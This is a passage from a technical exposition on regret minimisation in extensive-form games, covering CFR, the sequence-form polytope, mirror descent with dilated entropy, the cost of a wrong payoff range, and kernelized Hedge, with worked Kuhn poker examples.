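Balanced CFR uses Hedge at each information set. Replacing Hedge with regret matching multiplies its bound by the number of actions. Adaptive FTRL doesn't need the tree in advance because it estimates the relevant probabilities from the games it has played. When Fiegel and colleagues compared their two algorithms with balanced mirror descent and an older mirror descent method, all four performed about equally well, despite their different guarantees.

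### Neural networks

In the largest games, a table of regrets doesn't fit in memory, but a neural network can replace it. Deep CFR (2019), which Tang and colleagues list among the extensions of sampled regret minimisation, trains a network to predict regrets from sampled ones. Such training usually minimises the squared error, for which the best prediction is the mean of the samples, so unbiased estimates would give the right answer with unlimited data. With limited data, the network's error grows with the variance of the estimates. An estimate eight times as large counts up to 64 times as much in the squared error, so a few rare hands with large multipliers can dominate the training. Multiplying all payoffs by ten also multiplies the squared error by a hundred and changes the effective step size, unless the program rescales its targets. Schmid and colleagues suggested in 2018 that sampling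 variance might explain why Monte Carlo CFR had not used function approximation. The discounted neural method that Xu and colleagues published in 2025 trains an additional network to estimate the values of positions and uses it as a baseline.

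## Mirror descent over the sequence-form polytope

Mirror descent updates a player's whole strategy in one step. It represents the strategy in sequence form, which stores products of the player's own probabilities so that the payoff is linear.

### The sequence form

A sequence is an information set paired with an action available there. Each sequence has a variable, the probability that the player makes all the choices that lead to that set and then takes that action. The empty sequence represents the start of the game, and its variable is fixed at 1. Romanovskii published the idea in 1962, and Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel developed it for computing equilibria in the 1990s. In *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies*, von Stengel (1996) proposed replacing the table of plans with the sequence form, whose size grows linearly with the game tree instead of exponentially.

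Player 1 in Kuhn poker has four sequences for each card. With the Queen, they are passing, betting, passing and then folding to a bet, and passing and then calling. The constraints on their variables are

$$x_{\text{pass}} + x_{\text{bet}} = 1, \qquad x_{\text{fold}} + x_{\text{call}} = x_{\text{pass}},$$

and no variable may be negative. The second equation replaces the usual total of 1 by the probability that the player passed in the first place. The Jack and the King have the same constraints, so player 1 has 13 variables (with the empty sequence) and seven equations. That leaves six free numbers, as many as in a behaviour strategy.

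Dividing each sequence's entry by its parent's recovers the behaviour strategy. For example, the probability of calling after a pass and a bet is $x_{\text{call}}/x_{\text{pass}}$, or any probability if $x_{\text{pass}} = 0$. Farina (2024) notes in *Foundations of extensive-form games* that every vector satisfying the constraints represents at least one behaviour strategy.

For a single card, the constraints describe a triangle whose corners are the plans "bet", "pass and fold" and "pass and call". Player 1's whole strategy set is the product of three such triangles, and its 27 corners are the 27 plans that Kuhn counted. *Representation of strategies in tree-form decision spaces* (Farina, 2021) states that, in general, the sequence-form polytope is the smallest convex set that contains all the deterministic strategies.

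Now suppose player 1 holds the Queen and player 2 the Jack. Write $y_{\text{pass}}$ and $y_{\text{bet}}$ for player 2's replies to a pass, and $y_{\text{fold}}$ and $y_{\text{call}}$ for the replies to a bet. This deal contributes

$$\tfrac{1}{6}\big(x_{\text{pass}}\,y_{\text{pass}} - x_{\text{fold}}\,y_{\text{bet}} + 2\,x_{\text{call}}\,y_{\text{bet}} + x_{\text{bet}}\,y_{\text{fold}} + 2\,x_{\text{bet}}\,y_{\text{call}}\big)$$

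to player 1's expected payoff. Every term contains one variable of each player, so the payoff is linear in $x$ when $y$ is fixed and linear in $y$ when $x$ is fixed.

Adding up the six deals gives a payoff of the form $x^\top A y$, where $A$ is a 13 × 13 matrix. Only 30 of its 169 cells are non-zero, one for each leaf. In general, the cell for two sequences that end at a leaf holds the payoff there times the probabilities of the chance moves on the way (Farina, Kroer and Sandholm, 2021, *Better Regularization for Sequential Decision Spaces*). Even with 52 cards, each player has only 209 sequences.

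The sequence form also removes the averaging problem, because its variables already include the own-reach weights from the averaging formula. In the earlier example, player 1 held the Queen, passed and then called in one round, and bet immediately in the other. In the order pass, bet, fold, call, the two vectors are (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0, 0). Their plain mean is (1/2, 1/2, 0, 1/2), so the average strategy always calls after passing, as it should.

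A linear program can compute an exact equilibrium from this form. Write the two players' constraints as $Ex = e$ and $Fy = f$, as Kroer, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2017) do in *Theoretical and Practical Advances on Smoothing for Extensive-Form Games*. For a fixed $x$, player 2 minimises a linear function of $y$. Linear programming duality turns this minimum into a maximum over one new variable per constraint of player 2, and the two maximisations combine into

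$$\max_{x \ge 0,\; v}\; f^\top v \quad \text{subject to} \quad Ex = e, \quad F^\top v \le A^\top x.$$

This program has 20 variables for Kuhn poker. The approach solved Rhode Island hold'em, a game with 3.1 billion positions, after a lossless reduction to about $5 \times 10^7$. Kroer and colleagues report that the programs for larger games tend not to fit in memory. Even when one does fit, each iteration of the standard solvers takes too long.

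### From gradient steps to mirror descent

Iterative methods need only the payoff vector of the current round. Let $g^t$ be player $i$'s payoff vector in round $t$, with one entry per sequence, so that any strategy $x$ earns $\langle g^t, x\rangle$. For player 1, $g^t = A y^t$. The entry for action $a$ at information set $I$ is $\ell(I,a)$ from the proof of the CFR identity, which is the sum of the payoffs at leaves where $a$ was the player's last move, weighted by the probabilities of chance and the opponent.

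The simplest way to improve $x^t$ is to add $\eta g^t$ for some step size η. The result usually lies outside the polytope, so the player moves to the nearest point inside. The two operations together are the same as solving

$$x^{t+1} = \arg\max_x \Big\{ \langle g^t, x\rangle - \frac{1}{2\eta}\,\|x - x^t\|^2 \Big\}.$$

The player maximises the last round's payoff minus a penalty for moving away from the current strategy. Mirror descent replaces half the squared distance in this formula with a measure of distance better suited to the set.

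That measure comes from a distance-generating function $d$. The Bregman distance from $x'$ to $x$ is the amount by which $d(x)$ exceeds the straight-line prediction made at $x'$:

$$D(x\,\|\,x') = d(x) - d(x') - \langle \nabla d(x'), x - x'\rangle.$$

If $d$ is half the squared length, $D$ is half the squared distance. If $d$ is the negative entropy $\sum_a x(a)\ln x(a)$ on the simplex of action probabilities, $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\sum_a x(a)\ln\big(x(a)/x'(a)\big)$. The mirror descent step then has the closed form

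$$x^{t+1}(a) \propto x^t(a)\,e^{\eta g^t(a)},$$

which is Hedge.

Euclidean distance and Kullback–Leibler divergence differ most near zero. Raising an action's probability from 0.50 to 0.51 is about as large a change in Euclidean distance as raising it from 0.0001 to 0.01. In Kullback–Leibler divergence, the second change is about 180 times as large as the first.

The regret bound depends on two properties of $d$, its strong convexity and its diameter. The function $d$ is strongly convex with modulus μ with respect to a norm if $D(x\,\|\,x') \ge \frac{\mu}{2}\|x - x'\|^2$ for all $x$ and $x'$. Negative entropy has modulus 1 for the $\ell_1$ norm, and half the squared Euclidean norm has modulus 1 for the Euclidean norm. The diameter Ω is defined here as the largest value of $D(x\,\|\,x^1)$ over all $x$ in the set, where $x^1$ is the starting strategy.

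### The regret bound

Compare the player with a fixed strategy $x$. Since $x^{t+1}$ maximises a concave function over a convex set, moving from $x^{t+1}$ towards $x$ cannot increase that function, which gives

$$\eta\,\langle g^t, x - x^{t+1}\rangle \le \langle \nabla d(x^{t+1}) - \nabla d(x^t),\, x - x^{t+1}\rangle.$$

Writing out the definition of $D$ shows that the right-hand side equals

$$D(x\,\|\,x^t) - D(x\,\|\,x^{t+1}) - D(x^{t+1}\,\|\,x^t).$$

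This bounds the regret the player would have had with next round's strategy. The player actually used $x^t$, and the difference is $\eta\langle g^t, x^{t+1} - x^t\rangle$. Let $s = \|x^{t+1} - x^t\|$, and let $\|g\|_*$ be the dual norm, the most that $g$ can pay for a movement of length 1. The difference is then at most $\eta\|g^t\|_*\,s$, while strong convexity makes the last term above at most $-\frac{\mu}{2}s^2$. Whatever $s$ is,

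$$\eta\,\|g^t\|_*\,s - \frac{\mu}{2}s^2 \le \frac{\eta^2\|g^t\|_*^2}{2\mu}.$$

So each round's regret, times η, is at most $D(x\,\|\,x^t) - D(x\,\|\,x^{t+1})$ plus this amount. Over $T$ rounds the distances telescope, and dividing by η gives

$$R_i^T \le \frac{\Omega}{\eta} + \frac{\eta}{2\mu}\sum_{t=1}^T \|g^t\|_*^2.$$

This is the standard result; *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states it with the distance to the chosen $x$ in place of Ω. The first term is the regret from starting in the wrong place, and it grows as the step size shrinks. The second is the regret from reacting to payoffs that may not recur, and it grows with the step size. The proof doesn't restrict the payoff vectors, so the bound holds against any opponent.

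If every $\|g^t\|_*$ is at most $G$, the two terms are equal at the best step size,

$$\eta^* = \frac{1}{G}\sqrt{\frac{2\mu\Omega}{T}}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad R_i^T \le G\sqrt{\frac{2\,\Omega\,T}{\mu}}.$$

*Online Scalarization in Vector-Valued Games* (2026) derives the same step.

For a single decision with $n$ actions, entropy and a uniform start give Ω = ln $n$ and μ = 1, and the dual norm is the largest absolute entry. Adding a constant to all payoffs changes neither the regret nor the update, so one can centre the payoffs between −Δ/2 and Δ/2 and take $G = \Delta/2$. The bound becomes $\Delta\sqrt{T\ln n/2}$, which is half the bound given earlier for Hedge. For large $n$ and $T$, it matches the regret that every player incurs when coin tosses determine the payoffs.

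### What a wrong payoff range costs

$G$ is proportional to the payoff range Δ, so the best step size is proportional to 1/Δ. The regret bound for mirror descent therefore scales with Δ, and the user has to supply Δ before the first round to set this step size. The bound for CFR with regret matching also scales with Δ, but the user does not have to supply it.

Suppose the user believes the range is $c$Δ instead of Δ, and so takes a step $c$ times too small. The first term of the bound grows by the factor $c$ and the second shrinks by the same factor. The terms were equal, so the bound is

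$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(c + \frac{1}{c}\Big)$$

times the best one. The formula gives the same value for $c$ and $1/c$, so overestimating the range tenfold costs as much as underestimating it tenfold. The last column below assumes that the user sets the step for each run length with the same wrong guess.

| Error in the assumed range | Factor on the regret bound | Factor on the iterations for a given guarantee |
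|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 5.05 | 25.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 2,500 |

A small error in the step size raises the regret bound only slightly, and a tenfold error multiplies it by about five. The last row shows the effect of switching the payoffs from dollars to cents without changing the step size.

In the version of Kuhn poker that pays player 1 an extra 100 units per hand, using a payoff range of 204 instead of 4 does not change how CFR plays. In mirror descent, the same mistake makes the steps 51 times too small and the regret guarantee about 25 times worse.

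The sum in the bound contains only the payoff vectors that occur. If the largest possible payoffs never occur, larger steps would have been better, but the user cannot know this in advance. Some algorithms therefore set the step size from the payoffs seen so far, and regret matching is closely related to them.

### Dilation

The distance $d$ still has to suit the polytope, because each mirror descent step solves an optimisation problem over all the sequences at once, and a poor choice of $d$ makes that problem slow to solve. In *Smoothing Techniques for Computing Nash Equilibria of Sequential Games*, Hoda, Gilpin and colleagues (2010) named these polytopes treeplexes and found a construction that splits the problem into small pieces. Their program computed approximate equilibria for games more than 10,000 times larger than earlier methods could handle.

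Take a function $d_I$ for the action probabilities at each information set, such as negative entropy. Let $p(I)$ be the parent sequence of $I$, the player's last choice before reaching it, and let $x_I$ be the entries of $x$ for the actions at $I$. The dilated function is

$$d(x) = \sum_I x_{p(I)}\; d_I\!\left(\frac{x_I}{x_{p(I)}}\right).$$

The fraction is the behaviour strategy at $I$, and the factor in front is the player's own probability of reaching $I$. Information sets that the player's own actions rarely lead to therefore contribute little. One can also multiply each term by a weight. The simplest choice is a weight of one for every information set, and the effect of other weights depends on the size and shape of the tree.

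The Bregman distance splits in the same way. Writing σ and σ′ for the behaviour strategies of $x$ and $x'$,

$$D(x\,\|\,x') = \sum_I x_{p(I)}\; D_I\big(\sigma(I)\,\|\,\sigma'(I)\big).$$

A mirror descent step therefore maximises

$$\sum_I x_{p(I)} \Big[\sum_a \sigma(I)(a)\,g^t(I,a) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,D_I\big(\sigma(I)\,\|\,\sigma^t(I)\big)\Big].$$

At an information set with no later sets below it, the bracket depends only on the local probabilities. The factor $x_{p(I)}$ doesn't affect which of them are best, so the program can choose them without knowing how likely the player is to reach the set. The best value of the bracket is then a fixed number multiplied by $x_{p(I)}$, just like the payoff of the parent action. The program adds the number to that payoff and moves up one set.

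With entropy, each local problem has a closed form. Let $C(I,a)$ again be the sets at which the player may move next after $a$. Working upward from the last moves, the program computes

$$S(I,a) = g^t(I,a) + \sum_{J \in C(I,a)} S(J), \qquad S(I) = \frac{1}{\eta}\ln \sum_a \sigma^t(I)(a)\,e^{\eta S(I,a)},$$

and sets the new strategy to

$$\sigma^{t+1}(I)(a) = \sigma^t(I)(a)\,e^{\eta\,(S(I,a) - S(I))}.$$

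If the program needs the vector $x^{t+1}$ itself, it multiplies the probabilities in a pass back down the tree. The whole update takes time proportional to the number of sequences.

$S(I)$ is a soft maximum of the action values, lying between their mean under the current strategy and the largest of them. When the step size η is small, it exceeds the mean by roughly η/2 times the variance of the values. As η grows, it approaches the largest value among the actions that have positive probability.

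CFR's recursion has the same form, but each information set passes up the mean $V(I) = \sum_a \sigma^t(I)(a)\,v(I,a)$. In CFR, an action's value is what the player would have earned by taking it and then following the strategy they just used. In mirror descent, the value also includes the improvement that the same update makes further down the tree, minus a penalty for the size of the change. Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2019) proved in *Optimistic Regret Minimization for Extensive-Form Games via Dilated Distance-Generating Functions* that mirror descent with any dilated function amounts to running a separate mirror descent learner at each information set, using payoffs corrected in this way. Because these updates are local, mirror descent can also use techniques known from CFR, such as skipping unpromising branches and spreading the updates over several machines.

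### One update with the King

Suppose both players in Kuhn poker choose uniformly at random, and consider player 1's King. Each of the two possible deals has probability 1/6. The payoff vector has the entries

- 1/2 for betting, since player 2 folds or calls with equal probability, and player 1 wins 1 or 2;
- 1/6 for passing, from the hands in which player 2 passes as well;
- −1/6 for folding after a pass and a bet, and 1/3 for calling.

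With η = 1, the update starts at the later set. The weights of folding and calling are $\frac{1}{2}e^{-1/6} = 0.423$ and $\frac{1}{2}e^{1/3} = 0.698$, which sum to 1.121. The new probability of calling is 0.698/1.121 = 0.62, and the update passes ln 1.121 = 0.114 up the tree. CFR would pass up the mean of −1/6 and 1/3, which is 0.083.

At the start of the hand, passing is now worth 1/6 + 0.114 = 0.281, and betting is worth 0.5. The new probability of betting is $e^{0.5}/(e^{0.5} + e^{0.281}) = 0.55$. The table compares this with CFR using either Hedge or regret matching as the local learner.

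| Update | Value of the later set | Value of passing | New probability of betting | New probability of calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror descent, η = 1 | 0.114 | 0.281 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| CFR with Hedge, η = 1 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Mirror descent, η = 6 | 0.226 | 0.393 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| CFR with Hedge, η = 6 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| CFR with regret matching | 0.083 | 0.250 | 1 | 1 |

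CFR and mirror descent differ little with the small step but noticeably with the large one. Against this opponent, passing and then calling earns 1/2, the same as betting. CFR computes the value of passing under a strategy that folds the King half the time, so it moves heavily towards betting. Mirror descent raises the probability of calling to 0.95 in the same update and includes most of that gain in the value of passing.

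Running Hedge directly on the three plans for the King confirms the result. Uniform play gives "bet" a probability of 1/2 and "pass and fold" and "pass and call" 1/4 each, and their payoffs are 1/2, 0 and 1/2. With η = 1, Hedge multiplies the probabilities by $e^{0.5}$, 1 and $e^{0.5}$ and rescales them to 0.555, 0.168 and 0.277. The recursion gives the same numbers, with 0.445 × 0.378 = 0.168 for passing and folding and 0.445 × 0.622 = 0.277 for passing and calling.

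The agreement is exact, because with weight one the dilated entropy for a single card is

$$x_{\text{pass}}\ln x_{\text{pass}} + x_{\text{bet}}\ln x_{\text{bet}} + x_{\text{fold}}\ln\frac{x_{\text{fold}}}{x_{\text{pass}}} + x_{\text{call}}\ln\frac{x_{\text{call}}}{x_{\text{pass}}}.$$

Since $x_{\text{fold}} + x_{\text{call}} = x_{\text{pass}}$, the terms with $\ln x_{\text{pass}}$ cancel, leaving $x_{\text{bet}}\ln x_{\text{bet}} + x_{\text{fold}}\ln x_{\text{fold}} + x_{\text{call}}\ln x_{\text{call}}$, the negative entropy of the distribution over the three plans. *On the Universal Near Optimality of Hedge in Combinatorial Settings* (2025) proves the same equality for decisions on directed acyclic graphs, which can model game trees.

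Game trees are therefore one case where a program can run Hedge on the exponentially large table without writing it out. Fan, Kroer and Farina (2024), in *On the Optimality of Dilated Entropy and Lower Bounds for Online Learning*, call this weight-one function DilEnt, and recent work such as *Tropical Gaussian Anticoncentration* (2026) still uses it. Hedge's bound applies with the number of plans replacing the number of actions. For player 1 in Kuhn poker, the bound is $4\sqrt{T\ln 27/2} \approx 5.1\sqrt{T}$, compared with $8.5\sqrt{T}$ for the tightest of the CFR bounds.

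This bound assumes that play starts with equal weight on all 27 plans. Player 1 then opens with a pass two times in three, because two of the three plans for each card begin with a pass. Starting from uniform behaviour instead raises Ω from ln 27 to ln 64, since the least likely plan has probability 1/64.

The example also shows that a wide payoff range can slow mirror descent. For 1,000 rounds, the best step by this bound is 0.041. If player 2 keeps playing uniformly, each round shifts the logarithm of the odds of calling with the King by half the step, and player 1 calls 99 per cent of the time after about 230 rounds. If player 2 instead wins 40 units rather than 2 when they call the Jack's bluff with the King, as in the earlier variant, Δ rises from 4 to 42 and the step falls to 0.0039. After 1,000 rounds, player 1 still folds the King to a bet one time in eight, although player 1's payoffs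 with the King have not changed. Regret matching calls with the King from the second round in both games.

### Entropy and Euclidean distance

The main alternative to entropy at each information set is half the squared Euclidean norm, which gives the dilated Euclidean function. The recursion up the tree stays the same, but the update at each set now projects a vector onto the simplex instead of computing exponentials. Farina and colleagues (2021) call both dilated functions "nice", meaning that the full update takes time linear in the number of sequences $|\Sigma|$. The undilated Euclidean distance on the polytope is not nice, because its projection takes time of order $|\Sigma|\log|\Sigma|$.

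In the regret bound, entropy wins when there are many actions. For a single decision with $n$ actions and centred payoffs, the Euclidean length of the payoff vector is at most $\Delta\sqrt{n}/2$, and the diameter from a uniform start is $\frac{1}{2}(1 - 1/n)$. The bound is

$$\frac{\Delta}{2}\sqrt{(n-1)\,T},$$

compared with $\Delta\sqrt{T\ln n/2}$ for entropy. With a thousand actions, the factors multiplying $\Delta\sqrt{T}$ are 15.8 for Euclidean distance and 1.9 for entropy. With two actions they are 0.50 and 0.59, and with three 0.71 and 0.74, so at the information sets of limit poker the Euclidean bound is slightly better. Both grow linearly with Δ.

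With an entropy regulariser, mirror descent multiplies probabilities, so an action that starts with a positive probability never reaches zero. Euclidean steps add and subtract instead, so an action can drop to exactly zero after a few rounds and come back just as quickly.

In the earlier example of a swap, action A pays 1 and action B pays 0 for 1,000 rounds, and then the payoffs change places. With entropy and a step of 0.1, the odds in favour of A are $e^{100}$ to 1 at the swap. The player needs another 1,000 rounds to bring them back to even, and loses about 1,000 units in total. With Euclidean distance and the same step, the probability of A rises by 0.05 per round and reaches 1 after ten rounds. Any further lead for A is not recorded, much as in RM+. After the swap the probability falls by 0.05 per round, so the player switches completely in 20 rounds and loses 10.5 units.

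That forgetting comes from mirror descent as much as from the distance. Follow-the-regularised-leader, a close relative that keeps the sum of all past payoff vectors, would lose about 1,000 units here even with Euclidean distance. With entropy and a fixed step, the two algorithms produce the same strategies, because entropy never pushes a strategy onto the edge of the strategy set, where mirror descent would lose information. Farina and colleagues point out in the 2019 paper that follow-the-regularised-leader does not in general split into local learners. It values an information set by evaluating all past rounds under the newest strategy below that set, and that strategy keeps changing.

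Near-zero probabilities cause some trouble in either case. Entropy requires logarithms of tiny numbers. Kroer, Farina and Sandholm (2018) deal with this in *Solving Large Sequential Games with the Excessive Gap Technique* by computing the value that a set passes up from its most likely action. In the notation used here,

$$S(I) = S(I,a) - \frac{1}{\eta}\ln\frac{\sigma^{t+1}(I)(a)}{\sigma^t(I)(a)}$$

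for every action $a$, so the program is free to pick the one with the least rounding error. Any remaining error makes the probabilities of bad actions too small, which did not seem to affect performance.

The Euclidean version has no logarithms, but its curvature grows as the player becomes less likely to reach an information set. Its term for an information set $I$ simplifies to $\|x_I\|^2/(2x_{p(I)})$, which curves a thousand times as sharply when the player reaches the set with probability 0.001 as when they always reach it. *Asymmetric Perturbation in Solving Bilinear Saddle-Point Optimization* (2025) uses the function because its updates take little computation, but notes that its smoothness constant can become arbitrarily large near the boundary. Convergence proofs that assume bounded curvature therefore do not apply.

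The Euclidean version also needs weights for Farina and colleagues' 2019 theorem to guarantee strong convexity. The last information sets in a tree get weight 2, and each earlier set gets 2 plus twice the largest total weight that can follow one of its actions. In Kuhn poker, player 1's later sets therefore get 2 and the opening ones get 6. A larger weight increases the penalty for changing the strategy, so the opening strategy changes a third as fast as the later ones for the same payoff differences.

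These weights make Δ a poor guide to the step size across games. In experiments with optimistic relatives of mirror descent, Farina and colleagues used a step size of 2 in Kuhn poker and 200 in a ten-card version of Leduc poker. A player can lose at most 7 units in this version of Leduc poker, so Δ is 14, or 3.5 times the range in Kuhn poker. The larger range alone would call for a smaller step. But Leduc poker also has more betting rounds, which make the weights near the top of the tree much larger, and more possible deals, which make each entry of the payoff vector smaller.

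## Choosing the distance function: tree size, lower bounds and practice

The weights in a dilated distance function affect the regret bound for mirror descent,

$$R_i^T \le G\sqrt{\frac{2\,\Omega\,T}{\mu}},$$

only through the ratio Ω/μ of diameter to strong convexity. Multiplying the distance function by ten multiplies Ω, μ and the best step size by ten, and the strategies stay the same. The ratio is small when no strategy is far from the starting point and the function still curves sharply enough to stop the player from overreacting to one round.

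The norm matters as much, because it determines both μ and $G$, the largest size of a payoff vector. The dilated entropy that Kroer, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues studied in 2017 has modulus 1 in the Euclidean norm. In the $\ell_1$ norm, its modulus is $1/\|Q\|_1$, where $\|Q\|_1$ is the largest possible sum of the entries of a strategy vector. The Euclidean modulus is larger, but the Euclidean length of a payoff vector grows with the number of its entries. Farina and colleagues (2021) give the corresponding sizes of the payoff matrix. If each player has 1,000 sequences and no entry exceeds 1, the matrix can have size 1,000 in the Euclidean norm but at most 1 in the $\ell_1$ norm.

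### Three distance functions

The bounds below use four measures of a player's strategy set.

- $\|Q\|_1$ is the largest number of the player's sequences that a single complete plan can use. It is 6 for both players in Kuhn poker, leaving out the empty sequence.
- $D$ is the largest number of further decisions that can follow the player's first one. It is 1 for player 1 and 0 for player 2.
- $|A|$ is the largest number of actions at any information set, here 2.
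- $|V|$ is the number of distinct complete plans, which are the corners of the sequence-form polytope. To count them, add the plans that follow the different actions at an information set, and multiply the plans for different situations that may follow one action. In Kuhn poker player 1 has 27 and player 2 has 64.

Kroer and colleagues proved in 2017 that a dilated entropy whose weights grow towards the top of the tree has a ratio of at most $2^{D+2}\,\|Q\|_1^2 \ln|A|$. The weights have to grow because each dilated term has no curvature in one direction. If the player reaches an information set more often but behaves the same way there, every entry at that set grows in proportion, and the set's term changes only linearly. The terms higher up must supply the curvature in this direction, so the proof roughly doubles the weight at each level, which produces the factor $2^D$.

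The dilatable global entropy of Farina and colleagues removes that factor. They start from a weighted sum of $x\ln x$ over all sequences, which curves in every direction without relying on the terms above. They choose the weights so that this sum equals a dilated entropy on the polytope, which means the update can still be computed quickly by working up the tree. The ratio falls to the order of $\|Q\|_1^2\ln|A|$, with one factor of $\|Q\|_1$ from the modulus $1/\|Q\|_1$ and the other from the diameter.

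In 2024 Fan and colleagues found that setting all the weights to 1, the simplest choice, gives a ratio of at most $\ln|V|$. Since $|V| \le |A|^{\|Q\|_1}$, the ratio is also at most $\|Q\|_1\ln|A|$. The function was already known, but nobody had found a useful strong convexity bound for it in the usual norms.

### Norms that fit the tree

Fan and colleagues replaced the $\ell_1$ norm with one that follows the structure of the game. Let $y$ list the probabilities that chance and the opponents contribute to reaching each of the player's final sequences, those after which the player makes no further decision. For a vector $u$ with one entry per final sequence, the treeplex norms are

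$$\|u\|_{H,1} = \max_y \sum_\sigma |u_\sigma|\,y_\sigma, \qquad \|u\|_{H,\infty} = \max_x \sum_\sigma |u_\sigma|\,x_\sigma,$$

where $x$ runs over the player's strategies. Each norm is the dual of the other, so the first can measure strategies and the second payoffs.

Suppose player 1 in Kuhn poker switches from always betting to always passing and then folding. For each card, the entries for betting, passing and folding all change by 1, so the $\ell_1$ distance is 9. The treeplex distance is only 2, because player 1 holds one card at a time. Using the treeplex distance does not raise the bound on the length of payoff vectors. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, no strategy can earn more than 1, so $\|g\|_{H,\infty} \le 1$, which is also the limit on the largest entry.

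To prove strong convexity, we fix one $y$ and multiply each action's entropy term by the corresponding probability in $y$. The logarithms then cancel up the tree, as they did for the King in the previous section, and leave $\sum_\sigma y_\sigma x_\sigma \ln x_\sigma$ over the final sequences. The products $y_\sigma x_\sigma$ sum to 1, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this sum has modulus 1 in the distance weighted by $y$. The full function gives every entropy term weight 1. Since no probability in $y$ exceeds 1, the difference between the full function and the weighted sum is convex, so the full function also has modulus 1 in that distance. The argument works for every $y$, including the one that attains the maximum in the norm.

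If payoffs lie in a range of width Δ, centring them gives $G = \Delta/2$ and a regret bound of $\Delta\sqrt{(\Omega/\mu)\,T/2}$. The table lists the factor that multiplies $\Delta\sqrt{T}$ in Kuhn poker with 3 cards and with 52. The second ratio is given only up to a constant factor, which the table takes to be 1. The table also includes the earlier bounds for CFR with regret matching.

| Method | Ratio Ω/μ | Player 1, 3 cards | Player 2, 3 cards | Player 1, 52 cards | Player 2, 52 cards |
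|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilated entropy, growing weights | $2^{D+2}\|Q\|_1^2\ln\lvert A\rvert$ | 10.0 | 7.1 | 173 | 122 |
| Dilatable global entropy | $\|Q\|_1^2\ln\lvert A\rvert$ | 3.5 | 3.5 | 61 | 61 |
| Dilated entropy, weight one | $\ln\lvert V\rvert$ | 1.3 | 1.4 | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| CFR, counting information sets | – | 8.5 | 8.5 | 147 | 147 |
| CFR, constant M | – | 4.9 | 3.5 | 20.4 | 14.4 |

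With three cards, Δ is 4, so the weight-one bounds are $5.1\sqrt{T}$ and $5.8\sqrt{T}$. The number of iterations needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of the factor multiplying $\sqrt{T}$. For player 1 with 52 cards, the weight-one bound therefore requires about 1,000 times fewer iterations than the growing-weight bound and about 770 times fewer than CFR's basic bound.

Depth has an even larger effect. In the earlier example of ten two-way choices in a row, $\|Q\|_1$ is 10 and $D$ is 9. The three ratios are about 142,000, 69 and 6.9.

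The comparison with CFR depends on the choice of CFR bound. For player 2, most of the difference disappears with the constant M, which reflects that a hand passes through only one of the information sets in a group. If a player acts only once per hand, weight-one mirror descent and CFR with Hedge are the same algorithm when both use the same step size at every information set, because there are no later decisions whose values could differ between the two methods. The remaining factor of 2.4 for player 2 comes from the difference between the Hedge and regret matching bounds for two actions.

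### Hedge over every plan at once

Farina, Lee and colleagues (2022) first obtained the bound $\ln|V|$ by a different method. In *Kernelized Multiplicative Weights for 0/1-Polyhedral Games*, they ran Hedge, also called multiplicative weights, on the exponentially large table of plans without writing the table out. Their full algorithm, Kernelized OMWU, is "optimistic" (the O), meaning that its update also uses a prediction of the next payoffs.

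Each plan is a vector of zeros and ones, so its total payoff is the sum of the payoffs of the sequences it uses. Let $b(I,a)$ be the exponential of η times the total payoff of sequence $(I,a)$ so far. Hedge then gives each plan a weight equal to the product of $b$ over its sequences. The sum of these products over all plans is what the paper calls a kernel, and it obeys the same rules as the count of plans:

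$$K(I) = \sum_a b(I,a)\prod_{J \in C(I,a)} K(J).$$

With every $b$ equal to 1, $K$ is simply the number of plans from $I$ onwards.

To find the probability that Hedge uses a given sequence, the program sets that sequence's $b$ to zero and computes the kernel again. The probability is the fraction by which the kernel decreases. A player with $d$ sequences therefore needs $d+1$ kernel evaluations, but in a game tree these share nearly all their computation. The probability of action $a$ at $I$ is its term in the sum divided by $K(I)$, so one pass up the tree and one pass down are enough.

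In the earlier example of player 1's King, with player 2 choosing uniformly, η = 1 and equal initial weight on the three plans, the payoffs of 1/2 for betting, 1/6 for passing, −1/6 for folding and 1/3 for calling give $b$ values of 1.649, 1.181, 0.846 and 1.396. The kernel of the later set is 0.846 + 1.396 = 2.242, and that of the opening set is 1.649 + 1.181 × 2.242 = 4.297. Player 1 therefore bets with probability 1.649/4.297 = 0.38 and, after passing, calls with probability 1.396/2.242 = 0.62. Hedge on the three plans, whose payoffs are 1/2, 0 and 1/2, gives the same probabilities. With 52 cards, the program computes 104 kernels instead of updating $6.5 \times 10^{24}$ weights.

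The algorithm coincides with mirror descent under weight-one dilated entropy because the recursions are the same up to a logarithm. Write $K^t(I)$ for the kernel that determines the strategy $\sigma^t$. Dividing the new kernel by the old one gives

$$\frac{K^{t+1}(I)}{K^t(I)} = \sum_a \sigma^t(I)(a)\; e^{\eta g^t(I,a)} \prod_{J \in C(I,a)} \frac{K^{t+1}(J)}{K^t(J)}.$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by η turns this into the formula for $S(I)$, the soft maximum that mirror descent passes up the tree. Fan and colleagues credit the equivalence to another 2022 paper, *Efficient Φ-Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games via Online Mirror Descent*. Their own contribution was to derive the regret bound from the distance function alone, so that other algorithms using the same function can benefit from it.

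The kernel method also applies to other polytopes whose corners have coordinates that are all 0 or 1, such as the polytope of flows through a directed acyclic graph. In games, any theorem about Hedge or optimistic Hedge in table form carries over to the tree, with $\ln|V|$ in place of the logarithm of the number of actions.

### Can any algorithm do better?

For a single decision, coin-toss payoffs force every player to have regret of order $\Delta\sqrt{T\ln|A|}$. The 2024 paper extends this argument to trees by building a hard opponent from the last moves upward:

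1. At a last decision, each action pays according to its own fair coin.
2. At an earlier decision, one action leads to the hardest subtree and all others pay nothing, so the player may as well take it.
3. Where several situations can follow an action, the opponent divides the $T$ rounds into blocks, one for each situation, and always steers play there during its block.

For player 2 in Kuhn poker, only the first and third steps matter. The $T$ rounds split into six blocks of $T/6$, one per information set. Within a block the regret is of order $\Delta\sqrt{(T/6)\ln 2}$. The best fixed strategy picks the better action at each information set separately, so the six regrets add up to a total of order $\Delta\sqrt{6\,T\ln 2}$. Since $6\ln 2 = \ln 64$, this matches the upper bound up to a constant.

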